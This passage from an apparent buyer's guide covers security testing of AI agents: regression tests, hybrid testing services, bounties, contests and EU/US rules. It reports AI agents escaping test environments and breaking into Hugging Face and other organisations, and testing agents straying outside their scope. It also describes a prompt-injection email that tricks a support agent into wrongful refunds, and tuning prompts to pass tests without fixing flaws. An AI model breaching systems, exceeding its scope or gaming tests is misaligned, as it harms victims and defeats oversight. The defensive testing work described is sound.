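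2. Send the specialists' original email to a test copy of the agent 150 times and check the payment log. At a success rate of one in 50, that gives about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful refund if the flaw is still there.
3. Send a genuine complaint and check that the customer gets a refund. Otherwise an agent that refuses everybody would pass.
4. Run all of this on the old version, where the first two steps should fail, then on the repaired one, where everything should pass.

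The first step needs only one run, because it doesn't involve the model. At the prices in the earlier paper scan, the 150 emails would cost about $3.60. The shop should also count refund requests that the payment code refuses. If the agent makes any, it is still following strangers' instructions, and only the payment code is stopping the refunds.

Codex Security can write some of these tests. When feasible, it adds one that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. If it can't do so safely, it records the remaining "proof gap" so that nobody assumes the fix is proven.

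A good regression test covers more than the original flaw. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, recommends updating the test software so that it can find the same class of bug anywhere in the codebase. His company sells audits and an AI auditor, but following this advice doesn't require buying either. The shop's test could try someone else's order number in every tool that accepts one. It would then automatically cover the store-credit tool when a developer adds it.

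### Passing the test without fixing the cause

Suppose the shop's developers want to release on Friday and the test email still produces a wrongful refund. They could block the phrase "refund this to my new card" in the filter, or add a line about that trick to the system prompt. The agent would then pass all 150 runs, but the payment code would still accept any card. A developer who keeps adjusting the prompt until the test passes may sincerely believe the flaw is gone.

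Brundage and colleagues say auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. AWS does this in its benchmark by publishing 14,822 code samples without the correct answers and leaving 5,127 of the samples out of the score. Developers can't tell which samples count, so tuning a product to the test is harder than improving it.

The shop could ask the specialists to write 20 variations of the attack email, give ten to the developers and have somebody else keep the rest. If the agent resists all ten that the developers have seen but falls for four of the others, the developers have tuned it to the test. Once they have seen those four, the shop needs new ones to replace them. Step one of the regression test is harder to cheat, because the wording of an email can't affect it, but it should use a different card each time in case someone has blocked only the test card.

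### Which changes need which test?

The shop has three responses available: rerun the automated tests, hire a specialist for a day or two, or commission a new full assessment. At Synack's rates for senior testers, the short review would cost roughly $1,200 to $6,000. No study has established where the lines should go, but this is a reasonable start for the support agent:

| Change | Smallest sensible response |
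|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Automated rerun |
| Relaxed filter | Automated rerun, including all the attacks that the filter used to block |
| New version of the same model | Automated rerun with fresh attacks; short review if more of them reach the refund tool |
| Model from a different developer | Automated rerun and short review |
| New source of outside text, such as customers' photos | Short review |
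| New tool that pays out money or changes an address | Automated rerun and short review |
| New payment system, or permission for the agent to act as a member of staff | Full assessment |
| Newly published attack method | Automated rerun with the method added |
| Successful real attack | Short review at once; full assessment if it used a route that nobody had tested |
| A year since the last full assessment | Full assessment |

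How to respond to a change in the product depends on how much the change lets an outsider do. A new prompt may alter how often an attack works, which an automated scanner can measure with little effort. Giving the product a new tool makes possible attacks that nobody has written yet, so a person has to work out how the tool could be misused.

The last row is partly a matter of convention. Chaliasos thinks a three-year-old audit is almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, because attackers have learned so much since. He works on cryptographic software that protects large sums, where his claim is more plausible than it would be for a retailer. But small changes add up, and after 20 releases that each looked harmless, the agent may be very different from the one the specialists tested.

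The developer who wants to release a change shouldn't decide whether it is minor. The shop can build the table into its release software, so any edit to the file listing the agent's tools and permissions blocks the release until a second person chooses the response.

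## How do hybrid services divide work between people and machines?

In a hybrid service, machines do some of the searching, and people direct it, check it or add to it. The service takes over part of the shop's work of running the nightly scan, reading what it flags and deciding when to call a specialist. Hybrid services vary widely. One buyer might get a specialist who spends two weeks directing software as it tests the refund system, while another gets one who approves a list of findings at the end.

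| Arrangement | Who chooses the targets | Who confirms the findings | Who answers for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists direct testing agents | The client sets the scope, and the specialist picks what to pursue | The specialist | The testing firm |
| Machines search, people check | The client and seller agree on the scope, and software picks targets within it | Human reviewers | The testing firm, for the findings it passes on |
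| Contest or bounty | The organiser or developer | Judges working for the organiser or developer | Nobody, since no report covers the whole system |
| Subscription with expert days | The client, with the seller's advice | Software, a person or both, depending on the test | The testing firm, though some results may have had no human check |

### Specialists who direct testing agents

The first arrangement is an expert-led assessment in which software does the tedious parts. For the support agent, it might go like this:

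1. The shop and the specialist agree on the scope and the worst harms, such as a refund to a stranger.
2. Testing agents map the system and list the tools that text from an email can influence.
3. The specialist picks a promising route and has the agents try 300 versions of an email asking for a refund to a new card.
4. The agents return the attempts that seem to have worked. The specialist repeats them and checks the payment log.
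5. The specialist looks for ways to combine the weaknesses, sends the agents back to try them, then rates the findings and finishes the report.

IBM began selling a hybrid service on 19 October 2026. *IBM launches X-Force Advanced Proactive Security to put frontier AI to work* (Sims, 2026) describes models that help with mapping, writing exploits, ranking findings and drafting reports. IBM's expert chooses the model for each task based on measured performance, and validates its output "wherever the stakes call for it". This is not a promise to check everything, so a client should ask IBM which output the expert will validate.

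UltraViolet Cyber launched a similar platform, Solstice, in June. It runs specialised agents on more than 16 classes of vulnerability, and the company's testers make the final decisions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UltraViolet Cyber launches Solstice AI pentesting platform* that Solstice also stores confirmed findings and patterns of false positives from earlier tests. This saves time if last year's testers already worked out that an odd reply was harmless. A stored verdict could also hide a new flaw, for example if testers cleared the order lookup before a developer connected it to the support agent. The shop should therefore tell returning testers what has changed.

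UltraViolet says its tests run about 20% faster with Solstice, which would shorten a ten-day test to about eight days. This self-reported figure is more believable than Dreadnode's claim of reducing weeks to hours, because people still do the judging, which is slow.

TrustedSec's hybrid service is still mostly a plan. The consultancy announced on 8 October that it would use models from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive analysis and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks. TrustedSec says its consultants will direct the work, validate findings and remain responsible for the recommendations. It also says it will use the models only with a client's authorisation and will evaluate each use before expanding it, so a client booking a test now would need to ask which parts are already in use.

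Frontier developers also test their own systems this way. In November, OpenAI said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack its systems.

### Machines that search and people who check

In the second arrangement, software explores the system and people review what it finds. Synack's service works this way, using its agent Sara and a pool of researchers. According to Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, the pool has more than 1,500 people, and Synack agrees on the targets with the client before testing starts.

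Human reviewers can remove false positives, but they can't recover a flaw the software missed. Suppose the shop's system has 20 real flaws, and the software reports 12 of them along with 48 false ones. Perfect reviewers would remove all 48 false ones, and the shop would get a report that lists 12 real flaws and omits the other eight.

Synack says its researchers also find new and combined attacks that software misses. As evidence, it cites the Windows machine that the best agent in the university test failed to take over, but it doesn't mention that this agent outscored nine of the ten professionals. The shop should ask how many hours the researchers will spend searching for flaws themselves, since this determines whether they could find the eight missing flaws.

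IBM sells a version with less human involvement for testing external networks and low-risk web applications. The client sets the schedule, and IBM's testers set the policy and review whatever the software escalates. Human validation is optional. An agent that pays out money is not low-risk, so the shop would want the expert-led version.

### Contests that supply attacks

A contest brings in far more people than a consultancy could. The organiser builds test environments, outsiders attack them, judges decide which attacks worked, and engineers turn the successful ones into an automated suite for testing later models.

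Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, Arena, on 20 October 2026. The first competition had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants attacked agents through indirect prompt injection. The rules require a person to operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. The public can access only models with their safeguards on. In some private contests, vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and attack models without safeguards.

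Sponsors of these contests have an interest in the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on an earlier contest, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. Outside judges can help, and in 2025 both institutes evaluated submissions to another Arena contest, according to Gray Swan (2025).

Microsoft's contest, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, is probably the closest to the shop's problem. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), from Microsoft's security response centre, says entrants developed injections against specific defences. Microsoft then released the attacks as a dataset, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). The shop could adapt these emails to ask for refunds and send them to its own agent for little more than the cost of the model calls. The emails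 are almost two years old, and developers have had plenty of time to train against them, so a successful attack would be more informative than a failed one.

New attacks depend on people willing to devise them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable red teamers has shrunk because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots did. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges and invites top performers to work on tests for clients, so it also uses the contest to recruit specialists for the first arrangement.

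### What frontier developers pay for

A bug bounty is more like a contest that never ends. The developer publishes what it will pay for, and anyone eligible can send in a report. OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate programmes for ordinary security flaws and for failures of the model:

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Flaws in its software | $30,000 for most critical flaws; $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses | Higher pay for high-quality reports |
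| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other misuse | Not stated in the announcement | A hijack must work at least 50% of the time |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Private programme |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, May 2026 | New jailbreaks that work on many questions about biological threats | $35,000 | Application and confidentiality agreement |
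| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Not stated in the rules | Working proof; jailbreaks excluded |

Pogorelec (2026) reports the security rewards in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty (2026) excludes jailbreaks, which the company pays for through private programmes. OpenAI (2026) doubled the biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

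The 50% condition saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks. The email that steals a refund from the support agent would not qualify, because it succeeds only about 2% of the time. A company that wants reports of such attacks could instead ask for a minimum number of successes and a record of every attempt.

The developer has most of the power in these programmes because it both judges and buys the submissions. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company alone decides what deserves a reward, and it may store and use submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. Participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one. Anthropic can therefore use a successful attack to improve its own tests without outsiders learning that the attack worked.

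Bounties also give researchers little reason to look where the developer doesn't pay, so several may pursue the same well-paid flaw while nobody examines a dull part of the system. Under its security rules, Anthropic rewards only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who spends a week on a duplicate gets no reward.

### One budget for scans and experts

The fourth arrangement combines constant scanning with a reserve of expert time. IBM's clients commit to a single testing budget that they can spend on autonomous tests or specialists. IBM recommends how deep each test should go, how often to run it and how much human oversight it needs, but the client makes the final decision. Clients can also request a retest of each fix through the same website.

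Suppose the shop has $30,000 a year. A monthly autonomous test at $1,000, the cost in the earlier AWS example, would take $12,000. The remaining $18,000 would buy nine days of a specialist's time at $2,000 a day. If the shop runs the test twice a month, it can afford only three days. Unless it reserves the specialist's days in advance, routine tests may use up the money before anyone looks at the new refund tool.

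Sims says the same budget will go further as more testing becomes autonomous, which is true if the automated tests are as good as the ones they replace. But the seller probably also earns more when software does the work, so the client should ask for evidence of that quality before accepting the substitution. IBM's announcement mentions applications, networks, cloud services and mainframes, but not prompt injection, so the shop would need to check that the catalogue covers it before signing.

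### Checking is the slow part

Software can produce suspected flaws faster than people can check them, and bounty programmes were affected first. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one in July 2026 after receiving a flood of such reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January. Anthropic closes reports from scanners or AI models if they are false or purely theoretical, and it requires researchers to supply a working proof, which shifts much of the checking to them.

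*Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025), by the security consultancy SRLabs, reported that about 80% of the AI's findings in the firm's code audits were false positives. They sounded plausible, so someone had to review each one. The AI tools also missed most of the critical flaws that the firm's auditors found. SRLabs therefore had its auditors finish their own search for vulnerabilities before using AI. The AI then found a handful of real flaws that the auditors had missed, some of them serious.

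The models behind that figure are now well out of date, but newer accounts don't supply a replacement. In early 2026, SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* still recommended using AI late and narrowly, without giving a new error rate. *AI as a Force Multiplier for Security Engineers*, which Baird wrote for the blockchain auditor Sigma Prime, is more enthusiastic. Baird says engineers who use AI throughout a review already find more bugs, faster. The article's 80% figure is the share of findings in a sample of past reviews that repeated known types of bug, not how often the AI was wrong.

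Sigma Prime and SRLabs disagree less than they seem to. Both use AI early on to map unfamiliar code. Sigma Prime's engineers also use it to pursue their own suspicions, for example by asking where two database keys might collide. SRLabs objects to letting the tool flag possible flaws before the auditors understand the system, because they then spend their time sorting its output. Both firms leave people to judge how severe a flaw is, and both say AI struggles with a system's own business rules.

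SRLabs suggests that people review a finding only once it comes with evidence, such as a short program that reproduces the flaw, a failing test, or an explanation of how a stranger's input can reach a sensitive action. The rule is sensible, but it also screens out some real flaws, as AWS's benchmark showed. The shop could still have someone read a small sample of the findings that arrive without proof.

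### How long do 200 findings take?

Suppose software reports 200 suspected flaws in the shop's code and systems. A specialist needs 45 minutes to rule out a false one and two hours to reproduce, rate and write up a real one. These times are guesses, but checking a suspected flaw in code usually takes longer than reading a flagged email reply, which took two minutes in the earlier example. Here the false-positive rate means the share of reported flaws that aren't real.

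| | 80% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 160 × 0.75 hours = 120 hours | 40 × 0.75 hours = 30 hours |
| Real findings | 40 × 2 hours = 80 hours | 160 × 2 hours = 320 hours |
| Total | 200 hours | 350 hours |
| Time per real finding | 5 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Cost at $1,200 per eight-hour day | $30,000 | $52,500 |

The more accurate software creates more work because it has found four times as many real flaws. Each hour of checking confirms more real flaws, but the shop still needs almost nine weeks of one person's time. If the system had only 40 real flaws, software with 20% of its reports wrong could list all of them in 50 reports. Checking those would take 87.5 hours, or about 11 days.

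At the higher error rate, each finding takes an hour on average. A specialist booked for a 40-hour week would get through 40 of the 200 and confirm about eight real flaws, with no time left to combine them into a larger attack. The software's ranking of its findings therefore matters, because the specialist would not reach the flaw in the refund tool if it were number 150.

Better models may not make each check faster. ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, quotes an executive at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd who expects more capable models' mistakes to be more convincing and therefore harder to catch.

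### What buyers told Cobalt

Demand seems to be moving towards hybrids. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. Cobalt says preference for full automation fell by 20 percentage points in a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports a fall from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and says 47% now prefer a hybrid model. However, the magazine describes the fall as a drop in organisations that rely on automation alone, rather than in those that prefer it.

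Cobalt sells human-led testing, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The 20-point fall is too large to be chance if the two years' samples were comparable, but it measures opinion, which can lag behind changes in the tools. Cobalt also reports that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives from automated tools. Any team that uses a tool for long enough will probably see it miss something, and the WhatsApp reviews showed that skilled people miss things too.

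### What hybrids fix and what they leave

In a good hybrid service, specialists help by weeding out scanners' false alarms and by combining weaknesses, which scanners rarely do. Software can try the 300th version of an email, when a specialist would have run out of time or patience. The trial by Yu and colleagues supports having specialists direct the software more than having them only check its findings, since the testers who did so well with an agent were directing it.

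A hybrid service won't find flaws in anything outside the scope. If the shop leaves out the payment system because another team runs it, the service will miss the unchecked refund, just as an ordinary penetration test would. Testing agents may also go outside the scope, as they did hundreds of times in the same trial, so someone has to limit what they can reach.

Two services may miss the same flaws if they rely on the same AI models. IBM and TrustedSec, for example, both use or plan to use OpenAI's models through Daybreak. A customer that hires both for independent opinions might get two assessments based on the same model, although IBM also uses other tools and the two firms have different staff. The customer should ask each firm which models it uses to search for flaws.

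A hybrid service may send a client's confidential code to a model company. SRLabs uses outside providers that promise not to store or inspect its requests, but it doesn't treat the promise as a guarantee. In 2025 it was therefore setting up its own server for clients' private code. Running the most capable models there would have cost more than $500,000, so it chose smaller ones that came close to their results. A client that won't let its code go to a model company may have to accept a somewhat weaker search for flaws.

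A service that doubles the number of confirmed flaws may only add to the backlog of unfixed ones. Cobalt says two out of three high-risk flaws in AI products go unresolved, the worst rate for any type of test it runs. In its survey, 57% of leaders but only 15% of practitioners said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes.

### Telling expert work from a brief sign-off

"Human-validated" can mean that a specialist spent a day reproducing an attack or a minute glancing at it. Buyers can spot the worst cases by dividing the specialist's billed time by the number of validated findings. For example, one eight-hour day spent on 200 findings averages 2.4 minutes each.

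The shop should ask for a breakdown of the specialists' hours into searching, directing the software, checking and writing, and for a list of rejected findings with reasons. If the reviewer agrees with all 200 flaws the software suspects, either the software is extraordinarily good or the reviewer didn't check them properly. IBM's platform lists the results of its autonomous and expert-led tests together, so a client would benefit from having each finding marked with the name of the person who reproduced it, or with a note that nobody did.

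The findings are also good evidence of what the specialist contributed. A specialist who understands the shop's business will report something that depends on it, such as the trick of splitting a refund. If every finding would apply equally well to any other company's support agent, the specialist probably added little. The shop can also ask to speak to the person who did the testing and have them explain an attack that failed, because someone who ran the test will remember where the attack stopped and which control stopped it.

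A more demanding check is to plant a real flaw and a decoy in the test copy before the work begins. Finding the flaw should take some knowledge of the refund policy. The decoy could be a page that displays "administrator access granted" but doesn't grant any. A good team might miss the real flaw in a short test, so one miss proves little. Reporting the decoy as a confirmed break-in is harder to excuse, because anyone who had tried to use the access would have noticed that there was none.

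## What evidence do laws, certificates and customers require?

Regulators, corporate customers and insurers may all want evidence that an AI system is secure, but they accept very different kinds. Some want proof that somebody attacked the system, while others accept proof that the company has a procedure for managing risks. The online shop could have such a procedure without anyone having sent its support agent a hostile email. Frontier developers have the most specific legal duties to test.

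### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. Developers' main duties, set out in *Article 55* (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), are to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, run and document test attacks on them, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. The article doesn't require an outside tester. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), adds that developers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market.

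A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer that doesn't follow it must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission says the code's safety and security commitments are relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

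The Code is stricter than the Act about who tests a model. Both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test it. A developer can go without independent evaluators only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. The developer must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

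The Code also suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas Axios reported in July that some testers were getting only days. Its rules on access are vaguer. They mention a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree.

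For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples prove little about a test with 10,000 attempts, but they show what kind of attack the testers tried, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The Code requires less outside testing of the company's own security. It calls for regular independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". It also lists frequent red teaming and bug bounties, but developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims. A company with a large security team could therefore comply without hiring anyone to attack the servers that hold its model weights. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* welcomes the inclusion of bug bounties, a service HackerOne sells.

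Developers must complete a full assessment before release and repeat it if something seriously undermines its conclusions. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. Between full assessments, they run lighter checks, which can be automated. A scan report would be enough for these checks, but a full assessment must include open-ended testing and a serious attempt to draw out everything the model can do.

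After release, developers must also give selected independent evaluators free access to the model. Developers can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom to publish than researchers have under Anthropic's model bounty, where disclosure needs the company's consent.

### The Commission's new powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model itself, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

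So far the Commission has only requested information. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

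*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. On 4 December, its spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The cases concern AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing.

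The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to a second exclusion for the same activities in Article 2(8). The Huxiu article argues that the duties to test, secure and report therefore don't clearly apply to a model that the developer doesn't plan to release.

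The opposing argument is that a company can put a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into the company's own AI system can count as putting it on the market. Purely internal use is an exception, but not for models with systemic risk. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from developing a model, which would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover unreleased models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the broadest confirmed role was one that the company used only internally.

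The exemption looks strongest for a model that has never run outside an experiment. It is much weaker for a model that staff use every day to build products, and for a new test of a model already on sale. If the Commission or a court reads the exemption broadly, the duty to test will start too late for some of the most dangerous work, which often involves unfinished models without safeguards. The duty to report accidents could have the same gap. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the rule may not cover future incidents.

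### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The law doesn't require developers to hire an outside tester or run any particular test.

Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved (DLA Piper, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds "if any" to this last requirement, so a developer could comply by disclosing that nobody from outside had tested the model.

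SB 53 is clearer than the EU's rules on how to treat models that stay inside the company. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists internal use and the security of unreleased weights among the subjects the framework must address. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office assessments of the risks from internal use, according to ZwillGen.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers rewrote it to match California's law closely, so it too relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Unlike California's law, it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026),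 which could make the requirements more specific.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for large companies |
| Required testing | Evaluations and adversarial tests | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
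| Independent tester | Not under the Act; yes under the Code, with two exceptions | No |
| How often | Before release, when results become doubtful, and every six months for the most capable models | SB 53: a report with each new or substantially changed model, and a yearly review of the framework |
| Is a scan report enough? | Only for the lighter checks | Neither law sets a minimum |

### What the law requires of AI products

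None of these rules covers the shop, which only rents a model. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the recruiter's CV scorer would be. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to test them before sale against metrics they set in advance, and make them resistant to attacks such as manipulated inputs. Most companies will check their own compliance, but an outside body will have to assess some products, including certain biometric systems. A substantial change will require a new assessment.

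Those duties are not yet in force. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, August 2026) reported that the penalties were on hold. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The shop also has older duties. Under European and British data protection law, a company that handles personal data must have a process for regularly testing its security, where the risk makes that appropriate. The law doesn't specify penetration tests or outside testers. If the shop handles card numbers itself, the payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, generally requires both external scans every three months by an approved company and a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. The scans don't replace the penetration test, which must be done by someone independent of the people who run the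 system, though that person can be an employee.

### Proof of a process and proof of an attack

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accounting firm examines their controls, such as how they grant access to data and handle incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The criteria mention scans and penetration tests as ways to check controls but don't require a penetration test. The accountants might therefore confirm that the shop scans its servers every month even if no one has tested its agent by attacking it.

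ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An outside certification body checks that a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks of its AI and planned how to test it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company must define its own tests, so two certified companies can have very different ones.

AIUC-1 comes closer to providing the information a worried customer wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It calls for an audit of the controls at the company seeking certification, and for outside testers to attack the agent, including through its tools, at least every three months.

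| | Proves that someone attacked the AI? | Who checks | How often | Is the company's own scan report enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No | Accounting firm | Usually yearly | It can support one control, but not the whole report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Certification body | Every three years, with yearly audits | Only as evidence that the company followed its own test plan |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Auditor and outside testers | Yearly audit, with tests at least every three months | No |

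None of the three is mandatory. A SOC 2 report is still useful, because an agent is no safer than the accounts and servers around it. But a customer who wants to know whether a stranger can steal a refund needs a report from a test of that specific attack.

### A certified company that proved insecure

The US retailer Target passed its assessment against the payment card standard in September 2013. Two months later, attackers put malicious software on its tills and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. US Senate committee staff concluded in 2014 that the attackers probably got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security software had raised alarms, but the company didn't act on them in time.

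This case is old and didn't involve AI, but it shows how little outsiders may learn from a certificate. The assessors may have missed something, the company may have changed after they left, or it may have met the standard and still been easy to steal from. A customer who saw only the certificate couldn't have known which of these had happened. The shop's agent could fail similarly, because a certificate doesn't show whether staff would notice a strange series of refunds.

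### What customers and insurers ask for

Suppose the shop licenses its support agent to a supermarket chain. The supermarket's purchasing team will probably send a security questionnaire, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's widely used CAIQ. The CAIQ includes a question about whether the supplier has procedures for regular penetration tests by independent third parties. The supplier answers yes or no and can add an explanation. The supermarket can learn from a truthful yes that a procedure exists, but not whether the last test covered the agent.

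American universities use a questionnaire called HECVAT to ask suppliers more directly whether an outside party has assessed the product's security in the past year. Scanning is a separate question, so a scan report would answer only one of the two. But a supplier could answer yes to both after a conventional test of its website. The supermarket should ask for a summary of the test that includes the date, the scope and the attacks tried on the agent.

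Insurers have more reason than most buyers to care about the quality of a test, because they pay if it was poor. AIUC-1 links its certificate to insurance in an attempt to use that incentive. The arrangement is promising, but a company that both writes a standard and sells the insurance also gains when more customers want the certificate.

Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that excludes certain claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A good test report wouldn't necessarily remove such an exclusion. General liability insurance wouldn't usually cover stolen refunds anyway, so the shop should check its crime or cyber policy, in particular whether cover for losses when staff are tricked into paying a fraudster also applies when an AI agent is tricked.

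### Do compulsory tests help?

interface, a European think tank, argued during the drafting of the Code that outside assessment should be the default for frontier models. It said that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. This is a good argument, since there are too few evaluators and nobody will train more of them for customers who may never come. interface wanted exemptions only when a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code has a similar exemption, but also the one for models no riskier than their predecessors.

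A requirement also sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise do nothing. The Huxiu article describes an Illinois law that uses yearly third-party audits, which would go further than California's disclosure rules.

The main objection to compulsory tests is that companies can simply buy the cheapest report that meets the requirement. Suppose a supermarket requires its suppliers to have an "annual third-party penetration test". At Synack's rates for senior testers, $5,000 buys two to four days of work and $30,000 buys 10 to 25. Either test meets the requirement. A supplier that pays for the longer one will probably have more findings to explain to the supermarket, so the rule can put the more careful company at a disadvantage.

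This is more a reason to write better requirements than to have none. The Code's suggested 20 days, random samples and explanation of how the developer chose its evaluator make it harder to pass off a token test as a serious one, but the developer can still choose a lenient evaluator. The Commission could prevent that by appointing its own experts, but it has had that power for only four months.

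## How should a buyer choose and combine tests?

The online shop can't afford every kind of test, and each vendor will tend to recommend its own. Before talking to any vendor, the shop should work out what it most needs to know.

### From the worst harm to the test

The shop should start by writing down the worst plausible harm and estimating its size. Suppose the agent can issue 40 refunds an hour of up to £50 each, and nobody checks the payment log for 60 hours over the weekend. A thief could take £120,000. Working this out may suggest a fix before any testing. A limit of £1,000 a day in the payment code would cut the weekend's loss to £4,000 at most.

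Some harms are too small to justify paying for a test. OWASP's testing guidance suggests leaving out attacks whose success the company would accept, such as getting the agent to write a limerick, but keeping them on file in case circumstances change.

Next, the shop makes two lists. The first covers everything the agent reads that a stranger can influence, such as emails, photos and delivery notes. The second covers everything the agent can do or reveal that would hurt someone, such as issuing refunds or store credit, or disclosing customers' addresses. A serious attack has to use something on the first list to cause something on the second. If the second list is empty, cheap tests are probably enough.

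The shop then decides which claim needs evidence. "Our agent is secure" is too vague to test, but each of these claims points to a particular kind of test:

| Claim | Access | Method | Tester | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our servers have no known flaws | Scanner login | Automated scan | Own staff | Monthly |
| A stranger cannot steal a refund | Code, settings and direct use of the tools | Expert-led assessment | Specialists who did not build the agent | Yearly, and after risky changes |
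| This release is no weaker than the last | Test copies of both | The same attacks on each, plus new ones | Own staff | Every release |
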